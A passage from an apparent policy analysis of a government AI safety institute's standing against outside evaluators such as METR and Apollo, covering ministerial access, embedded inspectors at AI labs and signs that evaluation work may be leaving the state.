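The institute's other advantage is that it is part of government. Narayan has described its role as building evidence to inform government decisions. It can give ministers bad news in private without first showing a company the draft. METR can also write to Burnham, but he is less likely to read its letter to MPs. Parliament could also give ministers the power to send the institute's staff into a company, as it did with factory inspectors. Giving a private organisation that power would be much harder to justify.

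The outside evaluators compete with the institute for staff and for the companies' time, but they can only partly replace it, because they know more about how the companies work while the institute knows more about what an attacker could do with the results. Under this arrangement, the institute could still end up only reading other people's reports. Burnham's third principle calls for independent experts to check on developers, and he told MPs that they might be "embedded within the AI labs", but he did not say who would employ them.

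The answer to that question will be the best sign of whether the work is leaving the state. If companies invite the institute's own staff to work inside them, METR's access will have set a precedent that helped the institute. If ministers start to commission reports from METR or Apollo, or companies stop mentioning the institute when they describe their pre-release tests, the field's leading work will have moved outside government. A group of researchers leaving together to start a new evaluator would matter more than the same number leaving one at a time.
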